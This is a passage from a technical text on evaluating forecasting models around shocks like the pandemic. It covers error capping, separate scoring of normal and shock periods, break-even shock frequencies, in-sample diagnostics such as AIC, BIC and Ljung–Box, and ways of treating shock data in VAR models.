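A common cap is a percentile of the errors, such as the 95th, but one more shock quarter can sharply change its effect. Suppose model A's 40 errors are sorted from smallest to largest and the cap is the 38th. With two shock quarters, the 38th error is 1 and the cap removes the shock completely, but with three, the 38th error is 8 and the cap changes nothing.

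A fixed cap avoids this jump, but the ranking may depend on its level. In the forty-quarter example, the winner changes from A to B as the cap rises past about 7.7. If the cap is below both models' shock errors, both receive the same penalty in those quarters, so the comparison depends only on the normal ones. The cap should also be the same for every model, because a cap based on each model's own errors would be highest for the model with the largest errors.

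When an evaluation pools many series, capping errors at a percentile may mostly change the errors from small, volatile series rather than those from the shock. Evaluators should therefore put errors in comparable units before capping them, and report which series and dates the cap changed.

### Reporting normal and shock periods side by side

Scoring each period separately keeps all the information. The forecaster fixes the dates of the periods, then reports every model's error, the benchmark's error and the number of targets in each period. If there are enough data, the forecaster should score the recovery as its own period, since a model can forecast a collapse well and the rebound badly.

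An average score over the whole test period can hide how a model did during a shock. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, built prediction intervals for growth and inflation from the International Monetary Fund's forecasts and its past errors, and tested them on 2013–2023. Over the full period, the inflation intervals scored about as well as the benchmarks at most horizons, but in 2020–2023 alone they scored worse at every horizon except the shortest. The growth intervals still beat the benchmarks at three of four horizons in 2020–2023.

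Separate scores do not explain why a ranking changed. In their study of 120 US series, Carriero and colleagues found that foundation models did relatively better in 2020–2022 than before, and suggested that these models may handle structural breaks well. But they also point out that the models' training data included the pandemic. Such an advantage can be large. When they estimated the econometric models on data through 2022 and tested them on 1985–2019, those models clearly beat the foundation models, which they had previously only matched. The better results for 2020–2022 are therefore weak evidence that foundation models forecast well in a crisis.

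### A worked case: Parkinson's mortality

*Parkinson's disease mortality in the United States, 1999–2025* (Atif, Das and colleagues, October 2026) explains its treatment of the pandemic in unusual detail. The paper uses yearly, age-adjusted death rates per 100,000 adults aged 45 and over, counting every death with Parkinson's disease anywhere on the death certificate. The rate jumped from 36.6 in 2019 to 44.4 in 2020, fell to 38.9 by 2024 and rose to 41.0 in 2025, according to provisional data.

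Atif and colleagues combined a linear trend, a trend that gradually flattens, and an ARIMA model, which uses past values and past errors. They weighted each model by its accuracy in a rolling-origin evaluation with at least twelve years of training data. They kept 2020 and 2021 in the training data but did not score forecasts for those years. They argued that a model of the long-run trend should not have to reproduce an outside shock.

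They also acknowledged that every error they report is "more favorable than it would be if the pandemic years were included". They use the same errors to weight the models, so excluding the pandemic years affects the projections as well as the reported accuracy.

Another set of their forecasts, trained only on 1999–2019, gives an idea of how large the effect is.

| Year | Forecast | Actual rate | Miss |
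|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37.02 | 44.36 | 16.5% |
| 2021 | 37.25 | 43.13 | 13.6% |
| 2022 | 37.42 | 41.40 | 9.6% |
| 2023 | 37.57 | 40.16 | 6.4% |
| 2024 | 37.71 | 38.93 | 3.1% |
| 2025 | 37.82 | 41.03 | 7.8% |

The average miss is 9.5% over all six years and 6.8% without 2020 and 2021. There is a case for also leaving out 2022, because COVID-19 appeared on 6.2% of these death certificates that year, not much less than the 7.2% in 2021. Doing so would lower the average miss to 5.8%.

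In the main evaluation, the average error rose from 4.2% one year ahead to 13.4% at five years and 24.0% at ten. The ten-year figure comes from only four origins. With 2020 and 2021 excluded, the origins must be 2012 to 2015, with targets from 2022 to 2025. The death rate climbed steeply between 2014 and 2021, so all four forecasts started before most of that climb and ended after it. Part of the increase in error may therefore reflect this one change in trend instead of the longer horizon. Atif and colleagues stopped their projections at 2030 because 27 yearly values are too few to validate a much longer horizon.

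The climb began well before the pandemic, so excluding two years could not remove it from the test. At five years, the models forecast too low on average in 15 of the 16 population groups.

The main projection, based on all the data, is 41.7 deaths per 100,000 in 2030, with a 95% interval from 34.0 to 51.3. The projection based only on 1999–2019 is 38.3, with an interval from 29.6 to 49.5. The paper prefers the first because it uses six more years of data, and considers the 9% gap minor because it is narrower than either interval. The gap is harder to dismiss in the South, where the main projection is 46.7, 20% higher than the alternative of 39.1.

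They published a projection only for series with at least 20 yearly values, data up to the latest year and a five-year error of at most 20%. Fourteen of the 16 groups qualified. The other two, metropolitan and non-metropolitan counties, had data only to 2020, and every candidate model extended the pandemic peak to implausible values. For these two groups, they reported the past trend without a forecast.

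Excluding 2020 and 2021 could also have helped a group qualify. Among the groups that qualified, adults aged 45–64 had the largest five-year error, at 17.2%. The settings imply nine targets at that horizon. If 2020 and 2021 had counted, and the forecasts for those years had missed by more than about 33% on average, this group would have failed.

Death certificates also make it possible to remove COVID-19 deaths from the target instead of dropping whole years. Deaths with COVID-19 listed on the certificate account for 4.48 points of the 7.73-point rise in 2020. Without them, the rate that year was 39.88, and the forecast of 37.02 misses by 7.2% instead of 16.5%. The correction is imperfect because some COVID-19 deaths went unrecorded and some of the people who died would have died that year anyway. In most other series, the effect of a shock is even harder to isolate.

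### The case for and against exclusion

The main argument for excluding the shock is that a model's accuracy in one shock is weak evidence of how it will do in the next. A model can score best in 2020 because its forecasts were generally low, as the logarithmic model of hip replacements probably did. Dropping the shock also makes a steady difference between models easier to detect, which is why Iacone and colleagues advise treating the shock separately. Some forecasts are only meant to describe normal conditions. A hospital might use such a forecast to plan routine capacity and have a separate emergency plan for epidemics.

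The main argument against leaving the shock out is that users will experience the errors that the evaluation excluded. It also gives forecasters another way to search for a favourable test, because they could set the end of the shock at June 2020, December 2021 or December 2022.

It can also be unclear which changes belong to the shock. In the Parkinson's data, the death rate excluding recorded COVID-19 deaths still rose 8.9% in 2020 and stayed near its new level through 2025. If that rise was partly a lasting change, dropping 2020 from the score hid a real failure to forecast it.

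Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses of the score. Leaving the shock out is reasonable for ranking models in normal times, but it is a poor basis for estimating the expected error unless someone adds an allowance for future shocks.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Becker and colleagues describe their separate results for 2020–2023 as only illustrative because of the forecaster's dilemma, a problem that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) named in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If people judge forecasts only in cases where something extreme happened, a forecaster who always predicts disaster can beat one who makes the best use of the evidence.

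Suppose growth is 2% in 95% of quarters and −8% in the rest, with no warning of which will come next. The best forecast under squared error is the mean, 1.5%. An alarmist always forecasts −8%, and an optimist always forecasts 2%.

| Forecast | MSE, all quarters | MSE, crashes only | MSE, normal quarters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 1.5% | 4.75 | 90.25 | 0.25 |
| Alarmist, −8% | 95 | 0 | 100 |
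| Optimist, 2% | 5 | 100 | 0 |

The alarmist is by far the worst forecaster overall, but has a perfect score in the crashes. The general reason is that selecting targets by their outcomes changes which forecast is best. If S is the set of outcomes that count, the forecast f that minimizes

E[(y − f)² | y in S]

is the mean of the outcomes in S, not the mean of all outcomes.

For the same reason, removing extremes distorts the ranking in the opposite direction. In normal quarters alone, the optimist has a perfect score and beats the forecast that is best overall. But in this example, removing the crashes keeps 95% of the data and selects a forecast whose overall MSE is 5% above the minimum, whereas scoring only the crashes keeps 5% of the data and selects one whose overall MSE is 20 times the minimum.

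Exclusion does more harm when the forecast is about risk. If the optimist gives a crash a probability of zero, scoring only the normal quarters will never reveal the mistake, and anyone who relies on that probability will hold no reserves. Capping has a similar effect. With errors capped at 3, the optimist scores better than the mean forecast, with an MSE of 0.45 compared with 0.69.

If a forecast is explicitly meant to predict how fast the economy will grow without a crash, 2% is the right answer and normal quarters are the right test. The problem arises when someone uses the winning forecast as if it covered every possibility.

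Selecting forecasts by date can cause the same problem if the dates were chosen because of what happened, though the problem is usually milder because a period such as 2020–2023 also contains ordinary outcomes. It is safer to select using only information available at the forecast origin. For example, an evaluation could separately score every forecast made while an index of financial stress was above a fixed level, including those not followed by a crisis, so that a model that predicts crises too often is penalized for its false alarms.

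Lerch and colleagues also recommend scores that cover every period but give more weight to the forecast probabilities of extreme outcomes. In a simple version, each forecaster gives the probability that growth will be below −5%. The score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if growth is below −5% and 0 if not. Suppose the three forecasters give probabilities of 5%, 100% and 0%.

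- Best use of the evidence (5%): 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
- Alarmist (100%): 0.95 × 1² = 0.95
- Optimist (0%): 0.05 × 1² = 0.05

The correct probability now has the best score, but its lead over the optimist is so small that a real test would need many crashes to detect it.

### Every test period implies a shock frequency

Averaging scores over a test period implicitly assumes that shock quarters will be as common in the future as they were in that period. The assumed share was 50% in the original four-quarter test of models A and B and 5% in the forty-quarter test. Leaving the shock out makes it 0%. Forecasters rarely choose these shares deliberately.

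The alternative is to state a frequency p and combine the separate scores:

MSE(p) = (1 − p) × MSE in normal periods + p × MSE in shock periods.

| Share of quarters in a shock | MSE of A | MSE of B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.25 | A |
| 1% | 1.63 | 2.59 | A |
| 2.5% | 2.58 | 3.09 | A |
| 4.3% | 3.69 | 3.69 | Tie |
| 10% | 7.30 | 5.63 | B |
| 50% | 32.50 | 19.13 | B |

The frequency at which two models tie is often more useful than either model's score. If one model's MSE is lower by a in normal periods and the other's is lower by b in the shock, they tie at

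p* = a / (a + b).

Here a is 1.25 and b is 28, which gives a break-even share of 4.3%. The user then only has to judge whether shocks will be more or less common than that. The break-even share also depends on the error measure. With absolute errors, a is 0.5 and b is 2, so A is preferable if shocks make up less than 20% of quarters.

For the Italian hip replacements, this calculation resolves most of the conflict between the two test periods. The hierarchical model came last when all four years counted equally, which assumes that half of future years will be like 2020–21. It has the lowest combined MSE of the six models if fewer than about one year in five is like that, and few hospital planners would expect disruption more often.

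The answer is similarly clear for the euro-area nowcasts. Based on Siliverstovs's results up to 2019, the factor model beats the historical mean if recessions take up more than about 1.4% of quarters. Recessions had taken up 20% of them.

The estimate of the shock frequency should come from a longer history than the test period, or from similar series elsewhere, and it will usually be rough. One two-quarter shock in twenty years suggests a frequency of 2.5%. But if shocks arrive independently at a constant rate, a 95% interval for that frequency runs from below 0.1% to about 14%. Since 4.3% is well inside the interval, the history is not enough to determine whether A or B is the better choice.

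The shock errors come from a single event, and the next one may be milder. If both models' shock errors were half as large, at 4 and 3, the shock frequency at which the models tie would rise from 4.3% to 15%. A sensitivity range should therefore vary the size of the shock as well as its frequency. If one model wins throughout the plausible range, the forecaster can easily choose it. Otherwise, the forecaster can combine the models or choose according to which kind of error would do more harm.

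**Estimating the expected error.** The same formula gives the error to plan for. If shocks occur in 2.5% of quarters, model A's RMSE is √2.58 ≈ 1.6, compared with 1.0 in normal quarters and 2.0 in the forty-quarter test. The formula averages the squared errors before taking the root, because averaging the RMSEs of 1 and 8 with the same weights would give only 1.2.

### What to disclose

A report that excludes, caps or separates a shock should give the following information so that readers can undo the forecaster's choice and make their own.

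- **Dates:** when the shock starts and ends, the reason for those dates, and whether the forecaster chose them before seeing the models' errors.
- **Use of the shock data:** whether they entered the training, tuning, model weights, scores or significance tests.
- **Pretrained models:** whether their training data included the shock.
- **Number of targets:** how many the forecaster removed and how many remain at each horizon.
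- **Scores:** each model's and the benchmark's errors in normal periods, in the shock and overall.
- **Caps:** the level, how the forecaster set it, and which errors it changed for each model.
- **Shock frequency:** the assumed value, its source, the range tried, and the frequency at which the leading models tie.
- **Missing forecasts:** any series the forecaster declined to project, and why.

Over forty quarters, model A had an RMSE of 1.0 in the 38 normal quarters and 8.0 in the two shock quarters, while model B had 1.5 and 6.0. The forecaster chose which quarters to count as shocks before comparing the models, and kept those quarters in the training data. A has the lower overall MSE if shocks of this size make up less than 4.3% of future quarters, and the available history is consistent with frequencies above and below that.

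## Using in-sample fit when held-out data are unusable

A forecaster can exclude a shock from the evaluation only if enough normal observations remain to test on. In a short series, fitting the model may require all of them. The forecaster can then use an in-sample check, which measures how closely a model reproduces the data used to fit it. *The impact of COVID-19 on healthcare booking and cancellation patterns*, a Finnish study of private healthcare, estimated what bookings would have been from January 2020 to July 2021 without the pandemic. That period had no normal outcomes to test against, so the study relied on in-sample checks. It selected each model by its fit to weekly data from 2017–2019, then tested the errors for autocorrelation.

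### What the check consists of

A fitted value is the model's one-step forecast of an observation in the training data, and the residual is the observation minus the fitted value. Fitted values are often not true forecasts because the coefficients are estimated from all the data (*Evaluating forecast accuracy*, University of New Mexico lecture slides). For example, the index discussed earlier falls from 100 to 84 in its twentieth month. A model that adds the average monthly change to the previous value has a fitted value of 99.16 for the second month, which reflects a fall that happens eighteen months later.

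The usual checks are as follows.

1. Plot the fitted values and the data together, and look for stretches where the model stays too high or too low.
2. Plot the residuals over time. A drift suggests a missing trend, and a widening spread suggests that the variance has changed.
3. Test the residuals for leftover autocorrelation, which means that the model has missed a pattern it could have used.
4. Draw a histogram of the residuals. According to OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model*, part of an online textbook, forecasts don't need normally distributed residuals, but normality makes prediction intervals much easier to calculate.
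5. Compare the models' information criteria, which penalize fit for the number of coefficients.

The standard autocorrelation test is the Ljung–Box test. With n residuals and autocorrelations r₁ to r_m at the first m lags, its statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) × [r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + … + r_m²/(n − m)].

If no autocorrelation remains, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are m minus the number of autoregressive and moving-average coefficients in the model, according to MathWorks' *Residual Diagnostics*. Suppose a first-order autoregression leaves 60 residuals with autocorrelations of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. Then Q is 10.9, well above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, so the model needs more work. A pass would mean only that the test didn't detect autocorrelation, and the residuals could still be large.

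### AIC and BIC

Adding a coefficient to a regression never makes the fit worse, so a fair comparison has to charge for it. The two most common criteria are Akaike's (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC, also called SIC):

- AIC = −2 log L + 2k
- BIC = −2 log L + k log n

L is the likelihood, the probability density that the fitted model assigns to the data, and k is the number of estimated parameters. Lower values of the criterion are better. With normal errors, −2 log L equals n log(RSS/n) plus a constant, where n is the number of observations and RSS is the sum of squared residuals.

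Suppose two models describe 60 months of sales. The smaller model has three parameters and a residual sum of squares (RSS) of 240, and the larger one has six parameters and an RSS of 210.

| | n log(RSS/n) | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 83.2 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| Large model | 75.2 | 87.2 | 99.7 |

The large model has the lower AIC and the small model has the lower BIC, because with 60 observations BIC adds a penalty of log 60 ≈ 4.1 per parameter, compared with 2 for AIC. This gap grows with the length of the series. With enough data, BIC selects the correct model if it is among the candidates, while AIC estimates predictive accuracy. Either comparison is valid only if the models describe the same observations in the same units, so the AIC of a model of sales cannot be compared with the AIC of a model of log sales.

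### The sense in which AIC measures forecast accuracy

In their *Comment* on a paper by the econometrician Francis Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) show why the penalty is 2k. In a regression with k coefficients and independent normal errors with a variance of 1, fitting the coefficients makes the RSS smaller than the true model's by k on average. When the same coefficients are used to forecast a new, independent sample, their estimation error makes the RSS larger than the true model's by k on average, so the total gap is 2k.

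With 60 observations, six coefficients and an error variance of 1, the true model's expected residual sum of squares (RSS) is 60. The fitted model's expected RSS is 54 on the data used to fit it and 66 on 60 new observations. Adding a penalty of 12, twice the number of coefficients, to the in-sample RSS therefore gives an estimate of the RSS on new data.

The calculation depends on several assumptions.

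- The new data come from the same process as the old.
- The predictors take the same values again.
- The errors are independent and have a constant variance.
- The model contains the true relationship.
- The forecaster did not choose the model by searching for a good fit.

In a time series, the likelihood is the product of the densities the model assigns to each observation given the earlier ones. AIC therefore estimates accuracy one step ahead, not twelve steps ahead.

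### The case for using the full sample

*Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors* (Brooks, Burke and Stanescu, 2016) cites an earlier finding that it typically takes more than 100 test observations to show that one model is significantly better than another. That is over eight years of monthly data or 25 years of quarterly data.

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objects to economists using the Diebold–Mariano test to compare models, because it was meant for comparing forecasts. Researchers who have the models can compare them on the full sample, which he considers simpler and more compelling.

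Economists often find that a predictor is significant in-sample but not out-of-sample, and many conclude that the in-sample result was spurious. Inoue and Kilian question that conclusion in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (2005). In the 2002 working paper version, they call a test unreliable if it finds predictability too often when there is none. An ordinary F-test is reliable by that standard however many useless predictors the model contains, because its threshold rises with their number. Out-of-sample tests are equally reliable but have less power. In simulations with one extra predictor, the in-sample tests had more power at every effect size and sample split that Inoue and Kilian tried.

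Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, show where the power goes. They compare a regression with a larger one that adds q predictors, refitting both as the data grow. A Wald statistic measures how far the added coefficients are from zero relative to their uncertainty, and for one predictor it is the square of the t-statistic. For one-step forecasts with a constant error variance, the out-of-sample statistic is approximately

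T ≈ W_n − W_m + q log(m/n),

where W_n uses all n observations and W_m uses only the first m, before the test period begins. In simulations with 200 observations, the two sides had correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. The out-of-sample comparison amounts to taking the full-sample evidence and subtracting part of it.

Suppose one extra predictor has a t-statistic of 2, so W_n is 4, just above the 5% threshold of 3.84. If the evidence builds up evenly, the first half of the data gives a W_m of about 2. A test on the second half then gives 4 − 2 − 0.69 = 1.31. The 5% threshold implied by their formula is about 1.56, so the predictor is no longer significant. Starting the test three-quarters of the way through the data instead of one-quarter reduces power as much as discarding 42% of the sample would.

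These results concern whether the extra predictors have any effect, which Inoue and Kilian explicitly distinguish from the problem of choosing the better forecasting model. A predictor with a real but weak effect might lower the expected squared error by 0.04 if its coefficient were known. With 60 observations and an error variance of 4, estimating the coefficient adds about 4/60 ≈ 0.07, so leaving the predictor out gives better forecasts. For this reason, Giacomini and White (2003) argue in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* that an evaluation should test the whole forecasting method, including the estimation procedure and the choice of data used for estimation.

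### The case against it

If a researcher searches through 25 unrelated and useless predictors, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%. Hansen and Timmermann simulated such searches with 50 observations. The chance of a falsely significant in-sample result rose from 5% to more than 70% for models with one, two, three or four predictors from a pool of 25. The margin over the benchmark that counted as significant in-sample was much harder to reach out-of-sample. With four predictors per model, a researcher had to try 4,845 models for a 5% chance that one would beat the benchmark by that much.

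The protection comes from estimation error, which puts larger models at a disadvantage on new data. Some tests compensate large models for this disadvantage, which weakens the protection. It is also incomplete because, as Inoue and Kilian point out, researchers who have seen the out-of-sample results can go back and try another predictor. They propose raising the thresholds of both in-sample and out-of-sample tests to allow for the search. In their simulations with two candidate predictors, the in-sample t-test still had more power after this correction, but the F-test did not always beat out-of-sample tests that refitted the model at each step.

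AIC and BIC do not solve the problem. As Brooks and colleagues note, following Diebold, they give the same penalty to two models with the same number of parameters, even if one of them was chosen after a long search.

Models with almost the same one-step fit can give very different forecasts further ahead. Suppose an index has fallen to 84. One model repeats the last value and another moves 5% of the way back to 100 each month. Their forecasts for next month are 84.0 and 84.8, but after 24 months they are 84.0 and 95.3. In normal times, when the index is within 2 points of its average, the one-step forecasts differ by at most 0.1, so years of normal data are weak evidence about which model is right. The Finnish study likewise checked errors one week ahead, but its forecasts ran to 80 weeks.

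A partial remedy is to compute residuals at the horizon that matters, by using the full-sample coefficients to forecast twelve months ahead from each past date. The coefficients were still estimated from the outcomes being forecast, but an evaluator can rule out a model that does badly even with that advantage.

A full-sample estimate averages over the whole history, so it can obscure a recent change. If a predictor worked for 57 months and stopped working for the last three, its estimated coefficient is still about 95% of the old value and probably still significant, even though the correct value for the next forecast is zero.

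Inoue and Kilian cite theoretical work showing that, given enough data, the in-sample F-test will detect a predictor that works in only part of the sample, whereas out-of-sample tests may miss it. They consider this an advantage of the F-test. It is useful to an economist who wants to know whether a relationship ever existed, but a forecaster needs to know whether the relationship exists now.

Rossi partly agrees with Diebold. She accepts that out-of-sample tests can lose power, and that an in-sample test may be better for studying a specific feature of a model, such as whether its parameters are stable. But she doesn't think forecasters should infer accuracy from parameter tests, because a parameter break is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's forecasting performance to change.

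The relative accuracy of two models can change without a break in the coefficients. If an outcome depends on a predictor with a coefficient of 1, including the predictor lowers the MSE by the predictor's variance. When that variance falls from 4 to 0.25, nearly all the benefit disappears, although the coefficient is still 1. A break may also leave the comparison unchanged because it hurts both models equally. Rossi therefore recommends measuring forecast performance directly and locally, over stretches of time.

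### How much a late shock counts in the fit

The shock still affects an in-sample check. Brooks and colleagues show that the residual sum of squares from a linear regression exactly equals the sum of the squared one-step forecast errors from an expanding window, with each squared error divided by a factor slightly above 1 that allows for estimation error. For a model that estimates only a mean, the factor after t observations is 1 + 1/t.

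Suppose an index averages 100 over 59 months, with squared deviations that add up to 236, and then falls to 84. The new month adds 16² / (1 + 1/59) ≈ 252 to the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is more than half of the new total.

The shock can also distort the Ljung–Box test, so that a faulty model passes or a sound one fails. Suppose the squares of the 60 residuals from the earlier example, where Q was 10.9, add up to 240. If the last residual changes from near zero to 40, the total rises to 1,840 and every estimated autocorrelation shrinks by a factor of almost eight. Provided the residuals just before it are small, Q drops to about 0.2 and a faulty model passes. If the last two residuals are instead both 40 and the others are uncorrelated, the first autocorrelation is about 0.47, which alone gives a Q of about 14, and a sound model fails.

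### The same comparison with and without a dummy

A dummy variable that is 1 only in the shock month fits that month perfectly. The next table uses the same 60 months and adds a useful predictor, which lowers the sum of squared residuals in the normal months from 236 to 206.5. The predictor was at its average in the shock month, so it explains none of the fall. The forecasts assume that it stays at its average. The parameter count includes the error variance.

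| Model | Parameters | RSS | AIC | BIC | Forecast for next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 487.7 | 129.7 | 133.9 | 99.7 |
| Constant and predictor | 3 | 458.2 | 128.0 | 134.3 | 99.7 |
| Constant and dummy | 3 | 236.0 | 88.2 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Constant, predictor and dummy | 4 | 206.5 | 82.2 | 90.5 | 100.0 |

Adding the dummy to the constant lowers the AIC by 41.6 and raises R² from 0 to 52%. That is a very large improvement by the usual standards, but the forecast changes by only 0.3. The AIC's penalty cannot correct for this because it is derived for new data in which the predictors take the same values, and this dummy will be 0 in every future month.

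The dummy is still useful if every model has it, but comparing a model that has it with one that doesn't is a mistake. Without the dummy, adding the useful predictor raises the BIC from 133.9 to 134.3, so a forecaster who relied on BIC would discard the predictor. With the dummy in both models, adding the predictor lowers the BIC from 94.5 to 90.5. In a regression like this one, including the dummy gives the other coefficients exactly the values they would have if the forecaster deleted the month.

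In-sample fit is also no help in choosing between kinds of dummy. As long as the shock month is the last in the data, the variables for a brief outlier, a level shift and a change in trend are identical, so all three models have an AIC of 88.2 even though their forecasts differ.

### Why fast-adapting models look good

A shock that lasts several months also favors models that follow the latest data closely. Suppose the index varies around 100 with a variance of 4 for 57 months, then around 84 for the last three. In a normal month, a constant average has an expected squared error of about 4. The last-value forecast has an error of 8 because it carries over the previous month's noise.

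| Expected sum of squared errors | Constant average | Last value |
|---|---|---|
| First 57 months | 228 | 456 |
| All 60 months | 970 | 736 |
| One more month, with the index back at 100 | 974 | 1,000 |

The last-value forecast has twice the squared error of the constant forecast in normal times, but it fits the whole sample better because it misses the fall once while the constant misses it three times. It would also miss any rebound, but the data end before one could occur. A single month of recovery would give the constant forecast the better fit again. If the index stays at 84, the last-value forecast is the right choice, but its better fit is not evidence that the index will stay there.

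Flexible models gain in a similar way. A curved trend can bend towards the last few points, and the large reduction in squared error easily outweighs the penalty for one or two extra parameters. The curve then continues downwards in the forecasts.

### Fit and later accuracy for hip replacements

The Italian hip-replacement study allows a direct comparison because Ciminello and colleagues fitted six models to data from 2001–2019 and later checked them against the recovered volumes of 2022–23.

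| Model | RMSE in training | RMSE in 2022–23 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Poisson | 225 | 3,810 | 16.9 |
| Poisson | 1,379 | 5,871 | 4.3 |
| Logistic | 1,392 | 5,876 | 4.2 |
| Poisson log-normal | 1,397 | 6,374 | 4.6 |
| Inverse/power | 1,427 | 4,827 | 3.4 |
| Logarithmic | 1,673 | 8,862 | 5.3 |

In-sample fit was a useful guide to the models' ranking, since the best and worst models in training were also the best and worst in 2022–23, and only the inverse/power model moved more than one place. But it overstated the lead of the best model, the hierarchical one, whose error was 84% below the next-best model's in training and 21% below in 2022–23.

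In-sample fit was a far worse guide to the size of the error, understating it by a factor of 17 for the winning model. That model probably fit some of the noise in the data. If yearly volumes followed a Poisson distribution, even the lowest, 68,270 operations, would have a standard deviation of √68,270 ≈ 261, more than the model's typical error of 225. Overfitting explains only part of the gap, because the later forecasts were for three and four years ahead and a pandemic had come in between.

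The training results could also have given reason to doubt the pandemic test. Hansen and Timmermann suggest that a good out-of-sample result is more likely to be spurious if the model fits poorly in-sample, and they advise reporting both. The logarithmic model performed best in 2020–21 but had the worst in-sample fit of the six models.

### When in-sample fit is a reasonable screen

In-sample fit is more useful for rejecting models than for choosing the best one. A model that misses the seasonal pattern in every normal year is unlikely to forecast it in future years, and this failure is visible without test data. A ranking by fit is somewhat reliable under the following conditions.

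- The candidates are few, and the forecaster chose them before looking at the fit.
- Every model covers the same observations and treats the shock months in the same way.
- The ranking is the same with the shock months included and with a dummy for each of them. If it changes, it depends on the shock.
- The residuals from before the shock show no drift and no leftover autocorrelation.
- The forecasts are for one or a few steps ahead, or the forecaster has checked the residuals at the longer horizon.

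Even then, the residuals can't reliably show how much forecast error to plan for. In-sample fit also can't show whether the series will return to its old level, because all the models being compared were fitted to data that include the fall but nothing after it.

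## Fitting on data that end in the shock, and checking the intervals

A forecaster can test models on calm years, but the forecast people use has to start from the latest data. If those data end in a shock, the forecaster must decide how much to let the shock influence the model. The same model can produce very different forecasts depending on this choice, so an evaluation should treat each combination of model and shock treatment as a separate candidate.

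### How the shock enters the forecast

An example index varies around 100. Each month it keeps 80% of the previous month's distance from 100 and adds a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 2. After 59 ordinary months, the last at exactly 100, the index falls to 84. The fall can affect the forecasts in three ways.

- **Starting value:** With 84 as the latest value, the model forecasts 87.2 for the next month and 98.9 a year ahead. If the forecaster replaces 84 with 100, the model forecasts 100 throughout.
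- **Spread:** Counting the fall as an ordinary disturbance raises the estimated standard deviation from 2 to about 2.9, which makes every future interval 43% wider.
- **Coefficients:** The estimate of 80% hardly changes at first, because the index was at its average the month before. It changes a month later, when 84 becomes a predictor. If the index returns to 100, the estimate drops below 60%. If it stays at 84, the estimate rises to about 86%.

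Deleting the shock month as an outcome doesn't remove it as a predictor of later months. In a model with twelve monthly lags, it stays among the predictors for a year.

The common treatments differ mainly in the starting value and the spread.

| Treatment | Starting value | Intervals | Assumption about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shock as ordinary data | Actual | Somewhat wider | Disturbances of this size are part of the normal pattern |
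| Drop it from the fitting | Actual | As before the shock | The series recovers at its usual speed, without more large disturbances |
| Add a dummy for the disturbance (innovational outlier) | Actual | As before the shock | Same as dropping it |
| Add a dummy for the observation (additive outlier), or treat it as missing | Estimated value without the shock | Close to those before the shock | The series returns to its earlier path at once |
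| Raise the variance in the shock months, then let it fade | Actual | Wide, then narrower | Large disturbances continue for a while and die away |
| Let volatility drift over time | Actual | Wide for a long time | Volatility stays near its latest level |
| Let volatility drift and also jump | Actual | Moderately wider | Most of the rise was temporary, but another jump can come at any time |

### Dropping the shock or down-weighting it

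In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) estimated a vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts several series from the past values of all of them. They used monthly US data on employment, unemployment, consumption and prices from December 1988 to May 2020. The model's estimated response to a rise in unemployment became explosive when they treated the last three months as ordinary data, but looked normal when they dropped those months.

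They preferred to keep the months and multiply their disturbances by a factor s, which is 1 in ordinary times. Each month then has a weight of 1/s² in the fitting. The estimated factors were about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May 2020, so April counted about 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month. Dropping a month is equivalent to making s infinite, so keeping the months with such small weights gave nearly the same coefficients as dropping them.

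The two treatments differ in their intervals. Dropping the months returns s to 1 immediately. Lenza and Primiceri instead let it fade:

s, j months after May 2020 = 1 + (20 − 1) × ρʲ.

Their central assumption was a decay of 20% a month (ρ = 0.8), so the factor is still 6.0 after six months and 2.3 after a year. They had no data after May to estimate the decay from, so the width of the future intervals depended heavily on this assumption.

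Lenza and Primiceri concluded that ignoring the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". The journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), says only that it "may underestimate uncertainty". Later data gave the warning some support. Ho (2021), in *Forecasting in the Absence of Precedent*, reports that outcomes fell outside or at the edge of the 95% bands for forecasts made in June 2020 with a model that used only pre-pandemic data. By September, the two treatments of the pandemic data produced bands of similar width.

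Schorfheide and Song (2021) viewed dropping the shock more favourably in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*. Their VAR combined three quarterly and eight monthly US series. They published a forecast every month from April 2020 to August 2021, with coefficients estimated only on data available at the end of January 2020. The model did poorly in the second quarter of 2020, but from July onwards it was about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

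For later work, Schorfheide and Song recommended dropping the data from March to June 2020 and keeping all later data. They also tried Lenza and Primiceri's method in their own model. The central forecasts were similar, but the intervals were unreasonably wide because the extra variance faded too slowly.

The two sets of results are compatible. Pre-pandemic intervals could be too narrow in June 2020, when large movements were still to come, while intervals based on slowly fading volatility were too wide later. Both results come from a single recovery, so we can't tell from them how quickly volatility will fade after a different shock.

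Dropping the shock also assumes that the series still move together as they did before. Ho compares Schorfheide and Song's forecasts made on 30 June 2020 with the outcomes for the second quarter. The forecast for GDP was 12% below its level at the end of 2019, and the outcome was 10% below. For investment, the median forecast was 22% below and the 95th percentile was 16% below, but the outcome was only 9% below. Ho suggests that investment reacts less when people expect a downturn to be short. Coefficients estimated on older data could not capture that difference.

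### Choosing where the forecast starts

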